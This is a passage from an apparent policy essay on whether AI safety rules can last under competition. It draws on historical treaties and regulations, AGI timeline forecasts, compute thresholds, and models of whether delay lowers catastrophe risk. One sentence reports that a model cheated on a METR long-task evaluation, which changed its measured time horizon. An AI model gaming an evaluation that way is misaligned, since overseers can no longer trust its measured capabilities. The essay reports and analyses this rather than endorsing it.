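After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed that banks had to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that losses would fall on investors before depositors or taxpayers. Their agreement, Basel III, raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. American law added stricter supervision for banks with more than $50 billion in assets.

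Capital rules are a good test of whether safety rules survive competition, because a bank that holds more capital than its rivals usually earns less for each dollar its shareholders put in. Banks complained from the start, and in 2015 Greg Becker, who ran Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the asset threshold for the strictest supervision. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply some rules from $100 billion.

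Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, blamed the bank's managers first and his own supervisors second, but he concluded that looser regulation after 2018 had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. The old rules would have forced the bank to confront its problems earlier, though they might not have saved it, since few banks could survive withdrawals on that scale.

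Unlike the MAX crashes, the failure didn't produce a lasting reversal. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the biggest American banks by about 19%. The banks campaigned against the plan, partly with television advertisements, and by September 2024 Barr had cut the increase to 9%. Regulators still hadn't finished that version when Trump took office. In November 2025 they loosened a separate limit on how much the largest banks can borrow.

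Other countries responded to America's hesitation by delaying their own rules. In January 2025 Britain postponed its version of the latest Basel standards to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. The European Union twice delayed its rules on trading risk, citing the need for a level playing field. These delays fit an assurance game between governments that didn't trust one another to go ahead.

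Even so, large banks hold far more capital than they did in 2007. Competition and lobbying weakened the newest and most expensive additions to the rules, but the core of the 2010 Basel III agreement stayed in place. Governments remember what the crisis cost them, and a bank's creditors also have reason to want it well capitalized.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is one of the most successful international safety agreements. In 1987 about two dozen governments agreed to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century, because these chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and the world has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

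The CFC industry resisted regulation at first. DuPont, the largest producer, argued for years that the science was uncertain and the alternatives inadequate. It changed its position in 1986, when regulation looked likely and its own research on substitutes was promising. CFCs were a small part of its business, and regulation would create a market for substitutes that it stood to sell at higher prices.

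The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals, made it costly for countries to stay out. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and later stopped importing some products containing CFCs from them. A country that wanted to undercut the rest would have lost most of its customers. From 1990, a common fund helped poorer countries pay for the phase-out.

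In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, which meant someone was violating the ban. They used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within a few years. Scientists could detect the violation because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, whereas training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air.

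An even bigger difference is that CFCs had substitutes that kept refrigerators just as cold. If a safety rule forbids a dangerous AI capability that companies and armies want for its own sake, no harmless substitute will do the same job.

### Battleships

Rules on weapons are harder to maintain under competition, because a state that obeys while its enemy cheats may lose a war. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the classic attempt to stop an arms race by agreement. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They scrapped some ships, cancelled others, and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years. No inspectors checked compliance, but battleships are hard to build in secret.

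Navies competed in whatever the treaty didn't limit. It capped the size of each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, but not the number a navy could have, and navies built a new generation of cruisers at the maximum size. Another treaty in 1930 closed much of that gap for the three largest fleets.

Many Japanese officers resented a ratio that limited their navy to three fifths the size of America's. Their influence grew after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and its relations with the other powers worsened. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits ended on the last day of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, although the treaty had allowed at most 35,000.

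The treaty saved its members a great deal of money and held for almost 15 years after it was signed. It failed because one member decided it would be better off in an open race and the treaty gave it no strong enough reason to stay, not because members couldn't see what the others were doing.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and within about two years expanded its secret programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President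 Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second in command, later recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for biological weapons when it had nuclear ones. Soviet leaders evidently valued them more. They had no way to check whether the Americans had stopped, so America's restraint and its reasons for it did little to reassure them.

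The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a much better record. Its members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while international inspectors watch, and inspectors also visit chemical plants. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline. The delay came from the difficulty of burning or neutralising the agents safely and from local opposition to the disposal plants, rather than from any wish to keep the weapons. Eight countries eliminated more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the convention.

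Chemical weapons were also easier to give up. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive them, the wind can blow them back, and a nuclear power has more reliable ways to deter an attack. The treaty has been less effective where a government still saw a use for them. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its arsenal, and international investigators held it responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Salisbury in 2018.

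Better relations between Moscow and Washington may explain both the inspections under the chemical treaty and the compliance with it. Governments finished that treaty just after the Cold War, when both countries wanted to get rid of old weapons and were willing to let foreign inspectors in. They negotiated the other treaty in very different times, so the inspectors may not be the reason for the difference between the two.

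### The end of US–Russian nuclear limits

Nearly all the limits on American and Russian nuclear forces are gone, although they had the most thorough verification of any weapons rules. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Trump also complained that the treaty didn't bind China.

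That left New START, which took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments also sent each other thousands of notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

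The New START treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a binding replacement.

New START is the clearest evidence that verification alone can't keep a rule in force. For the treaty's first nine years, each side could inspect the other's missiles in person. From 2018 Russia disputed whether the United States had properly converted some submarine launchers and bombers that Washington no longer counted towards the limits, but the two countries still extended the treaty in 2021. It ended because relations collapsed over Ukraine and because American planners increasingly worried about China's growing arsenal, which the treaty didn't cover. A limit between two parties becomes less attractive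 when a third competitor is catching up, and an agreement between the leading American AI companies would have the same weakness if Chinese companies drew level.

### Landmines return to Russia's borders

The 1997 landmine treaty bans anti-personnel mines entirely. More than 160 countries joined, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia and China never signed.

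Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which had used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Finland had joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, the last in February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

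These countries gave up a cheap defensive weapon when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and changed their minds, without cheating, when it seemed possible. The treaty had always bound only one side of the border with Russia, like a safety rule that binds only the leader in the race Armstrong and colleagues model, and it lasted there only while the imbalance didn't seem to matter. Elsewhere, the great majority of members have stayed.

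### What the lasting rules have in common

| Rule | Verification | Military value of what it limits | Parties | Cost of compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Regulators' reviews, partly delegated to manufacturers | Low | National regulators and two dominant manufacturers | High when it delays a new model | Failed on the MAX, then became stricter |
| Bank capital | Supervisors, audits and stress tests | None | 28 jurisdictions | Moderate and permanent | Core intact, later additions weakened or delayed |
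| Montreal Protocol | National reports and air sampling | Very low | Nearly 200 | Low once substitutes existed | Became stricter, with one large violation |
| Washington Naval Treaty | None, but ships were hard to hide | High | 5 | High for a power that wanted to expand | Ended in 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Disputed | About 190 today | Low for states that don't want the weapons | In force, after a huge secret violation |
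| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections | Low for most states | 193 | High while destroying stockpiles | Declared stockpiles gone, some illegal use |
| New START | Inspections and data exchanges | Very high | 2 | Low while relations were stable | Expired in February 2026 |
| Landmine treaty | Mostly self-reporting | Low in peacetime, high on a threatened border | More than 160 | Low until a threat appeared | Five members left |

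Military value is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. States abandoned or broke rules on weapons they thought they needed, and mostly kept rules on those they didn't. But this explanation relies partly on hindsight, because one of the best signs that a state values a weapon is its refusal to give the weapon up. Judgements of value also change. Finland considered mines dispensable in 2012 and necessary in 2025, although the mines had hardly changed.

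The number of parties to an agreement explains little about whether it lasts. The Montreal Protocol, with nearly 200 parties, grew stricter, while the agreement with two expired. A large membership helped the Protocol because members refused to trade with outsiders, so each new member made it more expensive to stay out. The landmine treaty also had many members, but they couldn't restrain Russia enough for its neighbours to feel safe without mines.

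AI safety rules fall on both sides of this divide. Requirements to publish a safety framework or report an incident cost little and have almost no military significance, so they should last about as well as environmental standards have. The main danger to them is weak enforcement. A limit on how capable a model can be would be more like the limit on battleships, because it would restrict something that governments expect to matter in war. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a data centre is easier to see than what a company is training inside it.

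These eight cases are a poor basis for estimating how often safety rules survive, because they are famous, and rules usually become famous by failing dramatically or succeeding beyond expectations. The record would look better if it included the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries have obeyed, and worse if it included agreements that governments never reached because a rival wouldn't accept them. Freitas-Groff's referendums are a fairer sample, because he chose them by how close the vote was, not by what happened afterwards. But they reveal little about military competition, since no state referendum has asked voters to give up a weapon that an enemy was keeping.

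## How soon could AGI arrive, and how long would rules have to hold?

Some forecasters think AI could outperform top human experts at almost everything within about a year, while others put a similar milestone near 2050. The most important test of an AI safety rule might come before 2028, or the rule might need to last a hundred years, which is how long Freitas-Groff was able to track American policies.

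If AGI is close, rules have little time to erode, but lawmakers must write them quickly. If it is decades away, lawmakers can learn from their mistakes, but their rules will have to outlast many governments and several generations of the technology.

### What a yearly risk adds up to

If a rule has the same probability, p, of becoming ineffective each year, whether through repeal, weak enforcement or any other cause, it remains effective for n years with probability (1 − p)^n.

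| Yearly chance of losing the rule | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 8% |
| 3% | 91% | 74% | 48% |

A rule in force at the end of 2026 would have to last three years to reach the end of 2029, and 24 years to reach the end of 2050. To give it a 90% chance of lasting three years, its risk of failing can be no higher than about 3.5% a year. For the same chance over 24 years, the limit is about 0.4% a year.

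Both rates in the table are only illustrations, and real rules vary much more. The policies that narrowly passed in the referendums Freitas-Groff studied survived at a rate equivalent to losing about 0.2% of them a year. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months.

The example also assumes a constant risk, although competitive pressure may grow as AGI gets closer. Suppose the risk is 3% in ordinary years but 30% in each of the last two years before AGI. The rule then has a 48% chance of surviving if AGI is three years away and a 25% chance if it is 24 years away. Under these assumptions, short timelines help the rule much less than they do in the table.

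They also leave little time to legislate. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems are now due to take effect in December 2027. If a law proposed today took as long, it would take effect in August 2033. In June 2026, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act.

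California was faster. SB 53 took effect 15 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But if AGI arrives by 2029, many of the rules that govern it will be ones that already exist or that take only a few months to adopt, such as company policies and executive orders, which are also the easiest to undo.

### The evidence that AGI is close

AI already does some intellectual work that hardly any person can do. In late November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation (Bauschard 2026, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*). Mathematics suits AI especially well because a computer can check a proof, so these results are weaker evidence about work where nobody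 can quickly check the answer.

The best-known measure of progress in software is METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI agents tasks that skilled people have also attempted, then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

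METR (2026) estimated in January that AI models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete measured by how long a person would take, had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year and reach about two working years by late 2028.

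Timelines depend most on whether AI can speed up the research that improves AI. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They report that by August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Frontier AI research now employs thousands of people. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of one model.

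Whether that workforce would set off runaway progress depends on the returns to research, which the paper calls r. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research ability to make the next one come faster. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the central estimates from three areas of AI research range from about 1.2 to 1.9. If companies fully automated AI research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

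정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* that the researchers think AI could, within two years, automate most AI research projects that now take people months. But the estimates of r come from past research led by people, and returns could fall once the easier discoveries have been made or experiments have to wait for chips.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to look for signs that this feedback had begun. It found that the combined score of the company's models on a range of tests had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR's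 estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports these conclusions.

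### The authors of "AI 2027" return to 2027

The AI Futures Project became known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The project's researchers later moved their forecasts beyond that date, but brought them back in response to METR's report. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

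One estimate is that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This assumes that progress is 1.9 times its old pace and that 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI. But the 80% is METR's guess, and METR would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times its old pace. With the same 80% share, AI would then have raised the pace to only 1.24 times, which is a much weaker reason to expect an intelligence explosion next year.

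Lifland and his co-authors also used methods that don't assume any further acceleration. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue gives a date by the end of 2027, and extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028. The methods are not fully independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data from the past year. If progress that year was unusually fast, those estimates will all be too early.

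### Why other forecasters expect decades

The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it happens this century. Both groups answered in April and May, before METR studied Anthropic.

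One reason for the later dates is that AI is much better at work a computer can check than at other work. METR's November update included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers must constantly decide which questions are worth pursuing, so a model that writes excellent code could still be a poor replacement for them.

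Naam (2026) makes a related case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He compared time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a gap of 33 times amounts to only five doublings, or 18 months. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark is a poor guide to when AI could replace researchers, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether it will.

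The recent acceleration may also have little to do with AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. AI was doing little AI research then. Even in January 2025, it wrote only a single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code. People can therefore nearly double the pace of progress by finding a better training method, and such a gain need not lead to another.

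In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Hospitals, courts and companies have to change how they work before AI can transform them, and that takes years. The researchers take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

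If their argument is right, society has more time to deal with job losses than with catastrophic misuse. Someone who uses a model to make a weapon doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt AI. AI companies have already reorganised much of their research around AI, so slow adoption elsewhere may do little to delay an intelligence explosion.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

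| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace a company's human researchers so well that it would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI | Probably 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, according to Lifland and colleagues |
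| "Powerful AI" | Act as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Likely if current trends last another year or two, according to Amodei in June 2026 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI could replace AI researchers and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist, so someone could consistently expect the first milestone in 2027 and the last in 2050. The institute's milestone also covers every such occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years.

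Different definitions of AGI can't explain most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would meet the institute's standard in nearly every occupation, and Lifland and his co-authors think it may well exist before 2028. The groups therefore disagree about what will happen, mainly whether automated research will produce AI that speeds up research further, and whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to work that depends on judgement.

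The point when AI can do a company's research may matter more for safety rules than later milestones. Capabilities could then change faster than any legislature can respond, even if AI still can't do most other jobs. A government that planned around AGI arriving in 2050 could miss the period when its rules matter most.

### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, acknowledged that this hadn't happened. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

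"AI 2027" also predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised that estimate to roughly 75%.

In 2026, forecasts underestimated progress instead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. November's figure of about a working week is close to 40 hours, but the comparison with the forecast is rough because METR added longer tasks in the meantime.

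Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", has revised his forecasts repeatedly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the researchers too would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, he expected it in 2027. In his August model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's November report implied.

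Such large swings mean that any single date deserves little weight, even though forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. The measurements behind the forecasts are also uncertain. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that one model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

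The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any individual score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

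Lawmakers therefore can't plan around one date. If AGI is equally likely to be three or 24 years away, a rule with a 10% risk of ending each year has about a 40% chance of lasting until AGI arrives. If the yearly risk is 3%, the chance is about 70%.

### A compute threshold can expire without repeal

The survival example models the loss of a rule as random. A compute threshold weakens more predictably, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that such algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year.

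At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 15 months and less than 5 × 10^23 in three years. Anthropic's proposal to lower the American threshold tenfold would therefore delay the same problem by about 15 months. Amodei's plan for compulsory testing would also start at a compute threshold, so it would need regular revision.

The laws define training broadly, so a company can't avoid them by splitting training into stages. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble counts the original training, the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning towards that total. California's SB 53 counts both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's amended RAISE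 Act uses the same threshold.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American compute threshold, many far below it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the figures already include reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so the models stay outside California's law even though the state counts that compute too.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. The law applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may exceed it, but guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below it. If he is right, Anthropic still has to meet the law's general duties, but the duty to publish a safety report with each new frontier model doesn't apply to those Opus models.

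A company that never uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are. The leading companies are the least likely to stay under that threshold, because they keep using more computing power as well as better methods. But a developer a year or two behind them could match today's best models without crossing it. The law would then still cover the newest dangers, but it would miss older ones as they spread to more companies.

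Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it still covers a model that used somewhat less than 10^26 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it, and can change the threshold without a new law. California officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. The European rule can therefore adapt faster, but only if the Commission notices the model and is willing to act.

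Cheaper training also threatens agreements between countries that would rely on monitoring large data centres. backslashN points to a plan in which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If small clusters become large enough for dangerous training, inspectors would have to watch far more of them or accept that some of this training will go unseen.

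Pachocki's proposed limits are partly based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit wouldn't go out of date when training got cheaper. But Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, so a company could stay within the limit and still use that stage to make its model much more dangerous.

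Lawmakers could instead define a frontier model by what it can do. That would avoid both problems, but the tests would have to keep up with the models. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks, but it still warned in the title of its update that capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

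## Does regulation prevent a catastrophe or only delay it?

A rule can stay in force until AGI arrives and still achieve little if it only delays a disaster. Whether the delay also helps prevent the disaster depends on the kind of danger and on what people do with the extra time.

### Risks that recur and risks that come once

Some technologies pose a risk of catastrophe every year they are in use. Suppose that AI able to help design pathogens brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Over 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 39.5%. A rule that keeps such AI out of use for the first five years lowers that figure to 36.4%, but it only postpones the danger, because every later year still carries the same 1% risk. A rule that halved the yearly risk for all 50 years would lower the figure to 22%.

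Transition risk is the chance of catastrophe during the transition to much more powerful AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as a spike around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Afterwards the total risk would probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new AI can prevent other catastrophes. Delay can permanently lower a risk that people face only once, if they use the time to learn how to make AI safe.

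AI probably poses both kinds of risk. Misuse is a recurring risk, since each new person with access to a dangerous model could misuse it. Loss of control is closer to a transition risk, but only if the first superintelligence stays under control and helps to control its successors. If each new generation of AI has to be made safe separately, the risk of losing control recurs with each one.

### A five-year delay

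Some invented numbers show what a delay can and can't do. Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, continuously compounded. After t years the risk is

20% × e^(−0.1t).

A five-year delay cuts the risk from 20% to about 12%. But if safety work achieves nothing in that time, the risk stays at 20% and the delay only postpones it.

Now suppose the delay has a probability q of handing the lead to a less careful developer whose AI carries a 40% risk. The overall risk after five years is then 12.1% × (1 − q) + 40% × q, which exceeds the original 20% if q is above about 28%. Above that threshold, the delay does more harm than good. A one-year delay lowers the risk only to 18.1%, so it does more harm than good if q exceeds 8.7%.

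These limits assume that the careless developer learns nothing during the delay. If it adopts the same safety research as everyone else, its risk also falls, from 40% to 24%, and the five-year delay helps unless the chance of losing the lead is above 65%. Publishing safety research can therefore strengthen the case for delay as much as protecting the lead does.

### How fast does waiting make AI safer?

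The 10% is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year. That rate comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a year's pause.

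Gan asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety research, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a one-year delay would set the deadline at 30 months. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

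Under one policy, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety, then develops AI at its original pace and puts its spare computing power into more safety research. If research is at least 0.69 times as productive, the chance of catastrophe is at most 8%, compared with 75% in the main full-speed scenario.

In Gan's models, slowing AI development does more harm than good if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime. In Gan's study of racing laboratories, this is because existing AI remains dangerous while it is in use, so each extra month adds exposure. A rule that slows development could have the same effect if it also deprives safety researchers of AI models and computing power.

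### What does waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching immediately increases life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97%.

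Waiting can still be worthwhile if the risk is falling. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m the yearly death rate without superintelligence and n the death rate after a successful launch. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)].

With a risk of 20% falling 10% a year, as in the earlier example, the best delay is about three and a half months.

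Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks instead how to give humanity the best chance of surviving. Superintelligence would protect people from other threats, such as nuclear war, so waiting leaves them exposed to those. If the other threats carry a yearly risk h, the best time to launch is when the AI's own risk has fallen to h/(h + r). Applying both formulas to the same 20% risk gives very different answers:

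| Aim | Assumption | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest life for people alive today | Success gives 1,400 more years | 3.5 months | 19% |
| The same, valuing future years 3% less per year | Success gives 1,400 more years | 2.4 years | 16% |
| Longest life for people alive today | Success gives only 60 more years | 11 years | 7% |
| Best chance that humanity survives | Other threats carry a 0.1% yearly risk | 30 years | 1% |
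| Best chance that humanity survives | Other threats carry a 1% yearly risk | 8 years | 9% |

Progress in safety research is the same in every row. The answers range from a few months to decades depending on whose interests count, how much superintelligence would improve life and how dangerous the world is without it. People who agree completely about AI risk could therefore still disagree about a pause.

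Bostrom's shortest delays depend on assuming a huge gain in lifespan and on accepting a large chance of death for a small chance of a very long life. Under the 1,400-year assumption, a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone still counts as an improvement, because 4% of 1,400 years is 56 years. When Bostrom values each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, the delays lengthen, but not dramatically. All these calculations leave out future generations. Bostrom acknowledged in an online note that the paper had left out the aim of minimising existential risk and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

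In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Safety researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to test, and they will probably solve the easiest problems first. A rule that slows AI today could use up political support that a later pause would need. But in Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months of the takeoff, so a pause that starts even slightly late would miss much of it. Leading developers are also only months apart, so the one in front couldn't pause alone for long.

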